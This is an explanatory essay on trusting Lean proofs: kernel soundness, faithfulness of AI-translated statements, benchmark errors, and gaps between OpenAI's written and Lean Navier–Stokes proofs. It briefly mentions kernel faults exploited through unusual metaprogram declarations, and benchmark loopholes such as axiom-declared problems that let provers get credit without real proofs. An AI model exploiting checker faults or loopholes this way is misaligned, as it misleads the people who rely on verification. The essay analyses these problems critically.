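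This is also a much smaller assumption than relying on the official kernel for every new proof, which is safe only if no author, human or AI, ever finds a usable fault in it. Relying on con-leche requires the kernel to have been right once, about a fixed text that anyone can study. Exploiting the kernel faults of 2026 took unusual declarations submitted by a metaprogram, and people can search a single project for those. They can also recheck the project after every kernel fix, or with other checkers. Nanoda and lean4lean both accept the export labelled "con-leche".

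One could ask for a proof that those programs are sound, then for a checker of that proof, and so on without end. In practice people stop at programs small enough to read, or at agreement among programs that have little in common. Neither reading the programs nor comparing their results would reveal a contradiction in Lean's logic itself. If there were one, every correct checker would accept a derivation of it, and con-leche's soundness theorem would have a proof whether or not it was true. The evidence that Lean's logic is consistent comes from outside Lean, mainly from Carneiro's argument on paper that the logic has a model in set theory, and from the many decades in which set theorists have worked with inaccessible cardinals without finding a contradiction.

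Someone also has to read con-leche's theorem, because no checker, including the official kernel and nanoda, would detect a subtle error in its definitions of a set theory, a model or an accepted environment.

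## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A person has to read con-leche's theorem because no program can compare a formal statement with what someone meant by it. A kernel can check whether two Lean expressions match, but deciding whether a Lean statement expresses Fermat's Last Theorem means comparing it with an English sentence, or with what Fermat had in mind. Someone could translate the sentence into Lean and have comparator match the two formal statements, but a person would still have to judge the new translation.

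The problem is older than AI, but it has become more pressing with autoformalization, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical or technical language into a formal language. If the same system also writes the proof, nobody may have looked closely at the formal statement or the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in February 2026 that subtle errors in a formal statement can let a claim be "proven on a technicality", particularly when an AI system wrote the statement.

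Compilation is a very weak test of a translation. The system described in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) at first counted a translation as successful if the file compiled. In the first run, all five files were empty. Its developers then required at least one substantive declaration, and later added further rules. One later file had a correct definition but no theorem, and another stated only half of the theorem. Rules like these check the form of a file, so a file can satisfy them and still have the wrong meaning.

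### Errors that make a statement false or trivially true

Buzzard's post for the Xena Project gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem much like this one:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The statement is false, though it looks right. Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, so taking a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Lean still compiles the statement because a false proposition can be well-formed, but nobody can prove it. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes it.

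Other mistakes have the opposite effect. Naskręcki's lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (2026) gives an example based on the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. A bad translation is "if p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd." No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is vacuously true, and the kernel accepts a two-line proof of it. One could prove from the same hypotheses that p is even, or that p equals one million.

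Many errors come from the values Lean gives to expressions that mathematicians leave undefined. A function in Lean must return something for every input, so over the natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0, and over the real numbers 1/0 is 0. This is harmless by itself, since Mathlib's theorem that x/x = 1 has the condition x ≠ 0. But it can catch out a translator in either direction:

- Over the natural numbers, "a − b + b = a" is false, because 2 − 3 + 3 comes to 3.
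- "x² + y² − 2xy ≥ 0" is a small theorem about real numbers. Over the natural numbers it is trivial, because nothing is less than 0.
- "x/x = 1 for every real x" is false in Lean, because 0/0 is 0.
- "Some real x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics, but in Lean x = 0 proves it.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports an error that is much harder to spot. The original statement is that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix, with the unstated assumption that the matrices have inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix is therefore closed under both operations but lacks the identity, so the formal statement is false. Three human reviewers graded the translation's faithfulness at 10, 5 and 2.

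A single theorem can go wrong in both directions. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that a continuous function f on a compact set K, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum:

| Version | What it says | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If K is not empty, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | True, and needs a real proof |
| "Not empty" left out | For every compact K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | False, because the empty set contains no x |
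| Quantifiers in the wrong order | For every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) | Trivially true: take x = y |

A sound checker will reject every attempt to prove the false version, so the author eventually looks for the reason and thinks of the empty set. The trivial version is harder to catch because the checker accepts the proof, as the author hoped, and the only warning is that the proof is suspiciously short.

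A misstatement doesn't always make the proof suspiciously short. If a translation leaves out the harder half of a theorem, the proof of the remaining half may still run to thousands of lines.

### Statements that rest on thousands of lines of definitions

An experienced Lean user would catch most of these mistakes, because each statement fits on a line or two and uses familiar definitions. Checking a statement takes more work when it depends on definitions that Mathlib doesn't have.

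The Hodge conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, concerns varieties, which are shapes defined by polynomial equations. It says roughly that certain features of a variety come from smaller varieties inside it. In the discussion *The Hodge Conjecture* (2019), Buzzard asked how far Lean users were from being able to state it, and one of them answered "Quite far". A contributor has since proposed a formal statement for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of research problems in Lean. The statement takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which still lacks, among other things, the cycle class map that links the smaller varieties to the features.

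A shorter attempt, the repository *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, contains formal versions of all seven problems. In September 2026 Buzzard proved that its version of the Hodge conjecture was vacuously true. The definition of a variety included two conditions that only a variety with no complex points could satisfy, so the conjecture had nothing to apply to. The repository had also left the cycle class map unspecified, so the map could send everything to zero. No feature would then come from a smaller variety, so correcting only the definition of a variety would have made the conjecture false.

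The formal version of Yang–Mills, a problem about quantum field theory, had errors in the reverse order. The problem asks for a theory with certain properties, but a contradictory axiom in the formal version meant that no such theory could exist. After the maintainers fixed the axiom, a two-dimensional toy model satisfied the existence statement. A mistake in the formal version of P versus NP put every decision problem in NP, including those that no computer can solve, so P ≠ NP would have followed at once. The maintainers have corrected this mistake and no longer accept proofs of their Hodge and Yang–Mills statements.

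A formal version can also go wrong by turning a question into a proposition. The Clay Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem gives four alternatives. In two of them, smooth solutions always exist, and in the other two, they can break down. For a time, the repository included the proposition that at least one of the four holds. One can prove that without any fluid dynamics, much as one can prove "P = NP or P ≠ NP" without learning which is true. A request for a number has a similar problem. A solver asked for the smallest n with some property could answer "the smallest n with that property" and prove the answer correct, so a person has to decide whether an answer is informative.

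The longest formal statement so far may be the one for the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, in which any two combine to give another and each can be undone. The simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups. The classification lists them all, in several infinite families plus 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The proof on paper runs to about 15,000 pages. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines, which dozens of AI agents produced in 24 days under human direction.

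The formal statement is in *Tau Ceti*, a library from Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. People review its plans, but AI systems write all of its code. According to Buzzard, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

Buzzard considers Axiom's proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable because many possible mistakes would make the classification false. If the code for one sporadic group described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, and nobody could prove that the list was complete. But a mistake that made the list too broad would not block the proof. An entry that covered every finite simple group would make the theorem trivial, and one that let in a few extra groups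 would leave it true. A 43-million-line proof makes it unlikely that the theorem is trivial, but it is little evidence against a few extra groups.

A Lean statement can also be correct but express the wrong theorem. The Lean code for about 38 OpenAI papers does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that dates from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but which is not the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some formalizations were complete. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

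### How often statements are wrong

Researchers have found high error rates in the collections they use to test AI provers. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh compared the formal and informal versions of all 488 competition problems in miniF2F. They found discrepancies in more than half and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Many of the original statements had made the problem easier by dropping part of it or adding an assumption, and sixteen were impossible to prove. The benchmark had been in use since 2021, and people were still discovering unprovable theorems in it in April 2025 (*Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, 2025).

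*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports an automatic search for errors in 13 versions of five benchmarks, containing 10,318 problems in total, including duplicates. The software flags a subtraction of natural numbers, for example, unless it can prove that the result isn't cut off at 0. It raised 4,833 warnings, many of which may be harmless. In 398 cases it also produced a machine-checkable certificate of a fault, such as a counterexample. About half of those came from one benchmark, ProverBench, where many problems had been declared as axioms, so a prover could "solve" a problem by citing it.

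Such faults distort scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible as stated and on which two provers had scored zero. One prover then solved three of them, and the other solved two. On another benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well AI systems translate, using 227 statements from university textbooks. Their agent, built on GPT-5.2, could search for definitions and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges agreed that the translation was faithful for only 57.7%. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed the judges' check, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. Across the versions of the agent, access to error messages raised the share that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points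 came from translations the judges rejected.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each given one try and no tools, produced translations that compiled for about 95% of the statements. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% for each. A closer review attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors and most of the rest to the judge. Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it was partly grading its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, so the overall error rate is unknown.

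The judge's warnings became less useful because the models improved. Suppose a fraction e of translations are unfaithful, and the judge wrongly accepts a fraction m of those and wrongly rejects a fraction f of the faithful ones. Then:

```
share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)
```

Suppose the judge accepts 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of good ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are wrong, it rejects 270 of them along with 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 of them along with 99 good ones, and the share falls to 8%.

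Research problems are harder to state than textbook exercises. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes DeepMind's collection of 7,559 statements, sorts 291 corrected mistakes by their cause:

| Cause | Mistakes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The translator misrepresented the source | 140 | A condition in the source is missing |
| The translator overlooked how Lean's types or operations behave | 103 | "Every coefficient of the polynomial is odd" also covers the endless zeros above its highest power |
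| The translator misplaced a symbol | 9 | A bracket in the wrong place changes what a limit applies to |
| The source relied on an unstated convention | 23 | The source means "for all large enough N" but doesn't say so |
| Someone had misreported the original problem | 15 | A graph problem has "equal to" where it needs "at most" |
| The source contained a mathematical error | 1 | The problem as written is not the one its author intended |

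An audit of a fixed sample of 100 statements from the collection found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from the original but were no easier, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than they should have been. Only those last three could lead to a prover being credited with a problem it hadn't solved.

### Ways to catch a misstatement

Expert review can miss many errors in formal statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 statements by hand over ten months, each the main result of a recent paper in a leading journal. Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed every one. The team then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. A quicker review of an AI-written statement would probably miss more.

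The models also found that seven of the papers had left out an assumption the theorem needed to be true. The omissions were mostly trivial. For example, one theorem gives an upper bound involving the logarithm of a quantity. The bound fails when the quantity is 1, because the logarithm is then 0 and the bounded number is positive. In other papers the meaning was uncertain. A "solution" of a differential equation can be an ordinary function that satisfies it or one of several weaker things, and it was not always clear from the paper which was meant. When the intended statement was unclear, the team asked the paper's authors.

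AI review can produce many false warnings. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of problems with known errors, it found 91% of them, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so a person still had to sort them. Giving reviewers less to read also helps. OpenAI's August 2026 release of ten results ran to 249 pages, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that a reader can check the translation from a list of twelve Lean statements. The release gave their review status as "agent-reviewed".

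**Translating back** takes less work. One model translates the Lean statement into English, and another compares the result with the original informal statement. Ospanov and colleagues tested this on the translation system Herald, which had up to 128 tries at each problem. The automated judge rated 97.5% of Herald's translations on half of miniF2F as correct, while human reviewers accepted 62.7%. The English translation can hide an error in the Lean statement. For example, the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem becomes "for all natural numbers a, b and c", which looks correct to anyone who starts the natural numbers at 1.

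**Test lemmas** check a definition on cases with known answers. For the definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients in the table, a natural test is 1 + x. That test fails because the coefficient of x² is 0, which is even, and the author discovers that no polynomial meets the definition. An author can guard against vacuous theorems by giving one object that satisfies all the hypotheses. A single variety with a complex point would have exposed the faulty formal statement of the Hodge conjecture. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 test statements, but like the tests for proof checkers, they cover only the cases that someone thought of.

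**Trying to prove the negation** requires less foresight. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and people who inspect its successes mostly find misstatements. A disproof shows that the formal statement is false, and an unexpectedly easy proof may mean that it is trivial. If both attempts fail, the statement could still be slightly wrong, because a misstated problem can be as hard as the intended one.

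This also means that misstatements are likely to be overrepresented among solved problems. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave AI models 492 conjectures about integer sequences to prove or disprove, and the best model on the full set resolved 147. If, for illustration, 5% of the conjectures were misstated and models could resolve all of those but only 30% of the others, about 15% of the resolved conjectures would be misstated. The true figure may well be lower, because these conjectures use simple definitions, and a human review of 44 that an earlier system had resolved found no misstatements. Someone should still reread the statement whenever an AI system settles an open problem, as the maintainers of Formal Conjectures do.

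**Comparing independent formalizations** means having two people or systems translate the same claim separately, then proving in Lean that the results are equivalent. Any two true statements are formally equivalent, so once both have proofs, Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. A useful comparison therefore has to derive each statement from the other instead of proving both from scratch. Zhang and colleagues applied a test that checks for such derivations to 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted, and it confirmed 113 pairs as equivalent. The other 70 may differ in meaning, or their equivalence may be too hard to prove in a short search.

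Comparing definitions is often more informative. Someone could prove that Tau Ceti's version of each sporadic group has the same structure as a version from another source. Höhn's *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) builds 15 of the 26 groups and proves that they are simple and have the right sizes. Van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019) presented a statement of the whole classification for an older version of Lean, long before AI agents could have written one. In 2024, anticipating AI proofs, Johan Commelin wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive that "we still want to do the statement by hand". As with proof checkers, agreement is weaker evidence when the two versions share mistakes, and different language models tend to make similar errors.

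**Using definitions already in Mathlib** avoids much of this work, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis. Proving other theorems with those definitions also tests them. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes stating the hypothesis as part of a larger theory, which includes a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A badly wrong zeta function would probably have made some of those proofs fail. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI likewise used a statement other people had written, from Formal Conjectures, changing only such things as notation and imports.

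But an author can still pick the wrong definition from the library. A contributor to Formal Conjectures used Mathlib's `Partition` to state a problem posed by Erdős about splitting a group into pieces. The problem needs pieces that together contain every element of the group. Applied to subgroups, `Partition` instead requires the pieces to generate the group, which they can do while containing only a few of its elements. For much of current research, Mathlib has no suitable definition. Browning and colleagues went through 207 recent papers and judged that they could state the main theorem of only 40 directly from existing definitions.

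## What a formal check says about the proof on paper

A verified theorem often comes with both a paper and Lean code. The argument in the paper can be wrong even if the formal statement is right and every checker accepts the derivation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which fails at x = 0, where p is 1 and the product is −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a proof that compiled. But that proof used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the successful check showed nothing about the argument the model was given.

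### Is a written proof shorthand for a derivation?

On what philosophers call the standard view, which Saunders Mac Lane set out in *Mathematics, Form and Function* (1986), a proof is rigorous if someone has written it out, or could, as a sequence of inferences from the axioms of set theory. Hardly anyone writes proofs out this way. On this view, a proof on paper is a sketch with enough detail to make the translation routine.

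This leaves it unclear how a derivation that nobody has written could explain why readers accept the sketch. Jody Azzouni addressed this in *The Derivation-Indicator View of Mathematical Practice* (2004). Mathematicians agree about which proofs are correct far more than people agree about most other arguments, and Azzouni's explanation is that proofs indicate derivations, which a mechanical procedure could check. The mathematician doesn't need to have the derivation in mind, and different proofs may indicate derivations in different formal systems.

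One difficulty, which Fenner Tanswell raised in 2015, is that a single written proof seems to match many derivations. Bastounis and colleagues also give an example. For a symmetric matrix A, the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative. Their written proof changes coordinates to make A diagonal, which makes the trace visibly a sum of squares. The Lean proof that GPT-6 Astra produced from it instead uses the symmetry of A to show, without changing coordinates, that the trace is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Both arguments are correct, but it would be odd to call the second a written-out version of the first.

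Yacin Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (2022) gives an account of what makes a translation routine. For example, a student first proves from the definitions that the square of an odd number is odd, and afterward uses this as a single step. A trained mathematician knows thousands of such steps and checks a proof by recognizing them. Expanding each step into the smaller ones that once justified it would eventually reach primitive rules. Similarly, an author calls HOL Light's function CONJUNCT1 once, and the kernel runs several primitive rules. The account is idealized, since people also pick up steps from textbooks without seeing them justified, but it explains how a reader can follow a derivation that exists only in principle.

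Jeremy Avigad's *Reliability of Mathematical Inference* (2021) considers why most well-studied theorems hold up even though people make mistakes and one wrong step ruins a derivation. If a proof expanded to 10,000 steps and a reader misjudged one step in a thousand, the chance of judging every step correctly would be about 1 in 22,000. Avigad's explanation is that mathematicians organize their arguments so that mistakes tend to show. They split proofs into lemmas that readers can check separately, test claims on examples, compare them with similar results and look for another way to reach the same conclusion.

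These habits work only if somebody understands the argument. They don't help an AI-written paper that nobody can follow, even if it has the same layout as a paper they do help.

### Objections to the standard view

In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called Pythiagora that instantly determines whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because people learn more from proofs than from knowing that a theorem is true. Failed attempts to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, have produced methods that number theorists use throughout their field. Rav also argued that translating a proof into pure symbols loses its meaning, and that nobody can recover that meaning from the symbols alone.

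Someone who holds the standard view can accept the first point, since a view about what makes proofs correct needn't explain why they are valuable. The second point seems too strong for Lean, because a patient reader might reconstruct the ideas from a proof's named definitions and lemmas. But this is less plausible for the 17 million uncommented lines behind the Riemann hypothesis than for a proof of a hundred lines.

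William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for work on the geometry of surfaces and three-dimensional spaces, made a related objection in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought mathematics was reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, and only secondarily because they check formal arguments. He also described quickly proving a series of theorems early in his career about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then left the subject, partly because his papers hadn't conveyed how he thought about it. He put much more effort into explaining the background in his later work.

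Thurston was probably right about how most mathematicians come to believe theorems, but understanding can fail as a check. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem related to the homotopy hypothesis, which connects shapes with an algebraic description of them. Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998, but Voevodsky wasn't convinced that the theorem was false until 2013. Experiences like this helped make him a leading advocate of proof assistants. (OpenAI's October release includes a document on the homotopy hypothesis. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mathstodon user, believes that its Lean code does not state the main theorem.)

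In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against formal verification. They held that a proof becomes believable when colleagues read it, simplify it, teach it and use it in other work. As an example, they described an American and a Japanese group of topologists who had proved contradictory results and could not at first find the error in either proof. They predicted that formal verifications would be so long and dull that nobody would read them, so they would never become believable in this way. They were mainly criticizing program verification, but the argument applies equally to mathematics.

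They were right that nobody would read such proofs, but they underestimated how much a machine could do without readers and didn't foresee that a social process would grow up around the machine. The volunteers who rechecked the Riemann proof took part in such a process. Mathematicians still argue, test and look for mistakes, but they now examine statements, definitions and kernels. That process can justify belief in the theorem, but it doesn't involve the paper.

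### OpenAI's two proofs of Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with two proofs, one in English and one in Lean. Quanta Magazine reported that a group of 10,000 AI agents had found the result and that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in it. The Lean code is in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository. Its two main theorems are that, for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. One theorem rules out such solutions with bounded energy for flows in all of space, and the other is about flows that repeat periodically.

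Bastounis and colleagues point out that people use the word "autoformalization" for two tasks. In the first, the theorem already has a correct Lean statement, and an AI system uses a written proof as a guide to find any Lean proof that compiles. Working around a wrong step in the written proof helps the system succeed at this task. In the second, the system has to translate the whole text, keeping the meaning of each definition, lemma and argument. OpenAI's code succeeds at the first task, but Bastounis and colleagues found two places where it fails at the second.

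The first is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operator N, a derivative in a fixed direction on functions of two periodic variables. The lemma limits how large the derivatives of N⁻¹F can be, given limits on the derivatives of F:

```
written proof:  size of N⁻¹F up to m derivatives  ≤  C × size of F up to m + 4 derivatives
Lean proof:     size of N⁻¹F up to m derivatives  ≤  K × size of F up to m + 5 derivatives
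```

The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of F. The written version is easy to check by hand, though. Write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k, which is a pair of whole numbers. Ignoring constants, undoing N multiplies each wave by at most 1 + |k|, a bound that the paper establishes earlier. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most |k|ᵐ. If m + 4 derivatives of F are under control, the wave's original size is at most (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Together:

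```
|k|^m × (1 + |k|) × (1 + |k|)^−(m+4)  ≤  (1 + |k|)^−3
```

The number of frequencies at a distance of about r from zero grows in proportion to r. The waves at that distance therefore contribute about r × r⁻³ = 1/r², and the sum of these contributions is finite. So four extra derivatives are enough, as the paper claims, but the Lean code doesn't verify this. It uses a general-purpose lemma with a looser estimate, which needs five. Needing a fifth doesn't affect the final result, because the functions in question have derivatives of every order.

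The second discrepancy is more serious. It concerns inequality (10.19), which helps show that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The written bound depends only on the size of the difference between the solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. Bastounis and colleagues found the two bounds hard to compare. The written proof cites a known theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses a different argument that needs only an easier case. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the written one at almost every moment. But the Lean code doesn't verify the written derivation of (10.19), so a reader who doubts that derivation has to check it by hand.

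Bastounis and colleagues found their examples with some help from GPT-6 Astra, after telling it that they were worried about mistranslation, and then worked through the details by hand. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. An article by Reed (2026) on the news site El-Balad.com blurs this distinction by putting "Proof Error" in its headline, but it quotes Hansen as saying, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong." He added that they weren't calling it correct either.

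Reed quotes no response from OpenAI. The company's repository describes the code as formalizing "the results presented in" the paper. Neither discrepancy contradicts this description if "results" means the two main theorems, but the one involving Lemma 8.6 does if "results" includes every numbered lemma. Reed writes that OpenAI presents the two proofs as identical, which goes further than the repository's wording.

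Avigad and colleagues published the nearest thing to an outside assessment a week later. They see little doubt that the solution is correct but call the written proof "mostly incomprehensible." They also observe that many papers in OpenAI's October release differ from their Lean code in subtle or significant ways.

Authors can make such differences much easier to find by writing a "blueprint", as some formalization projects do. A blueprint links each lemma on paper to the corresponding statement in Lean, so a reader could compare Lemma 8.6 with its Lean counterpart directly. If all the statements matched, the Lean code would show that every lemma in the paper was true, although the paper's proofs of them might still be wrong. Having an AI system write a new paper from the Lean proof would not avoid the problem because, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, someone would have to check that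 translation too.

### A theorem about translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate all mathematical text faithfully, in a specific sense. Their example is a textbook that picks a polynomial p from a list and continues:

```
Let n be the least whole number for which p(n, x₁, ..., x₉) = 0
    has no solution in whole numbers x₁, ..., x₉.
Let r = 1/(n + 1).
Obviously (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.
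```

The last line is school algebra if n exists, but it may not. For the simpler equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no least n without a solution. Mathlib's function for the least element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation into Lean therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

Bastounis and colleagues hold that when n doesn't exist, the passage has no faithful translation and a trustworthy translator should decline to give one. So a translator that always responds correctly must determine whether n exists. They prove that no program can do this for every polynomial, even with an oracle that solves the halting problem by telling whether any given program eventually stops.

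They measure such difficulty with the Solvability Complexity Index, which counts how many limits a computation needs. The halting problem needs one. A program can guess that a given program never stops, run it for longer and longer, and change the guess if it stops. The guess eventually settles on the right answer, although an observer may never know that it is final. Deciding whether n exists takes two limits, one inside the other. Adding more alternations of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n gives questions that need three, four, or any higher number of limits. No finite number is enough for a translator that must answer all of them, which is what they mean by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem."

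The theorem has less bearing on checking a paper than this suggests. It applies only to a translator that must always answer, and Bastounis and colleagues write that a good one will sometimes have to say it doesn't know. The theorem also covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out translating a particular paper correctly, just as Turing's proof that no procedure decides every mathematical question doesn't stop people from proving individual theorems. An author who defines n as the least number with some property should normally give a reason to think such a number exists. Mathlib has a function, `Nat.find`, that returns the least such number only when given a proof that one exists. A translator that used it for the textbook passage would get stuck at the point where it had to supply that proof.

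One can also dispute the assumption that the translator has to know whether n exists. In 1905 Bertrand Russell analyzed "the present king of France is bald" as the claim that France has exactly one king and he is bald. On this analysis the sentence is false but meaningful. One could likewise translate the textbook passage as "there is a least such n, and the equation holds for the corresponding r." This translation is faithful whether or not n exists, and finding out whether it's true is a separate task. Frege, and later P. F. Strawson, thought that a sentence about a nonexistent king is neither true nor false. The impossibility theorem depends on something closer to their view.

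The same paper gives more worrying evidence from practice. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations matched the books. In one book, Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalized. When Lean users looked at that book, Jack McCarthy couldn't find one of those formalizations without a fatal error.

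### Certainty without understanding

Bastounis and colleagues remarked in October that a correct but incomprehensible Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would lack much of what people want from a proof, because they mainly hope for ideas that apply elsewhere. The proof that Alpöge released in November came close to this, since mathematicians were confident of the theorem before anyone had published a full explanation of why it is true.

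This is closer to Rav's Pythiagora than anything that existed when he wrote, but the machine he imagined only output "true" or "false". The Lean library contains a complete argument that people or AI systems can analyze. Mathematicians can also use the result before they understand it, as volunteers did when they derived Robin's inequality from it.

Publication customs are already changing. Computational Complexity describes Lean as a time-stamp in the Navier–Stokes work, which people use to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way that others can follow. One commenter there compared such proofs to a computer algorithm for finding integrals, which gives no insight but is all that many applied mathematicians need. Another asked whether Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, had advanced science or merely solved a problem. A third replied that Perelman's techniques have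 found other uses. Whether its techniques find other uses seems a fair test of an AI-written proof too, but that takes years to find out.

Many mathematicians doubt that understanding will follow automatically. In September 2026, 25 Fields medalists initiated a declaration that calls solving problems a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and warns that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) had appeared in June, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. Its working group describes proofs as providing both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why a conclusion is true. The group wants authors to provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate." It also suggests that mathematical organizations could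 require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce, a rule under which the Riemann proof would count as verified but unfinished.

Avigad and colleagues put more weight on what happens to the formal proof afterward. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so in their view a Lean proof of it is useful only for what people can do with it beyond confirming that it's correct. As an example, they describe Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, for which the company Math, Inc. produced an AI-written formalization while a team was still working on its own. The team found that cleaning up the company's code was more trouble than starting again, so it threw the code away. For Navier–Stokes, where the theorem was new and the paper hard to follow, they agree that the formal check mattered a great deal. They also credit some AI results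 with adding to understanding, including OpenAI's on the unit distance conjecture, which other mathematicians later built on.

Checking can also leave people more time for ideas. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that formalizing a theorem by hand to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, but he uses AI translation when he only wants to find out quickly whether a result is correct. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations typically has five or six largely separate parts, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest. Taylor and his collaborators verify each part as they finish it, which lets them take bigger risks with the next. He estimates that about ten hours of Lean classes were enough for him to check that his own papers were formalized correctly, though it presumably helped that he already knew the results.

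## How a claim about a program becomes a theorem

Proving that a program meets its specification requires a mathematical definition of what programs in its language do when they run. This definition is called the language's semantics.

A simple semantics treats the computer's memory as a state, which gives each variable a value, and each command as a change of state. If x is 4, the command `x := x + 1` leads to a state in which x is 5. If x is 255, the result depends on the language. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so x becomes 256. An unsigned eight-bit number in C goes back to 0. With the same type, a debug build of a Rust program stops with an error called a panic. A proof that used the wrong definition of addition could be logically valid and still not apply to the program that people run.

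A specification usually consists of a precondition, which must hold when the program starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. For a program that divides a by b and returns a quotient q and a remainder r, they could be:

```
precondition:    a ≥ 0  and  b > 0
postcondition:   a = q × b + r  and  0 ≤ r < b
```

If the postcondition left out r < b, a program could satisfy it by setting q to 0 and r to a, without doing any division.

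Another way to specify a program is to write a second one that is slow but obviously right, then prove that the two always give the same result. De Moura recommends this shortcut in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*

### Hoare triples and weakest preconditions

In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation for claims about programs. The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if the command C starts in a state where P holds, and C finishes, then Q holds afterward. For example:

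```
{ r ≥ b }   r := r − b   { r ≥ 0 }
```

A triple in this sense doesn't guarantee that C finishes, so a program that runs forever satisfies every postcondition. Logicians call this partial correctness. Total correctness also requires the program to finish.

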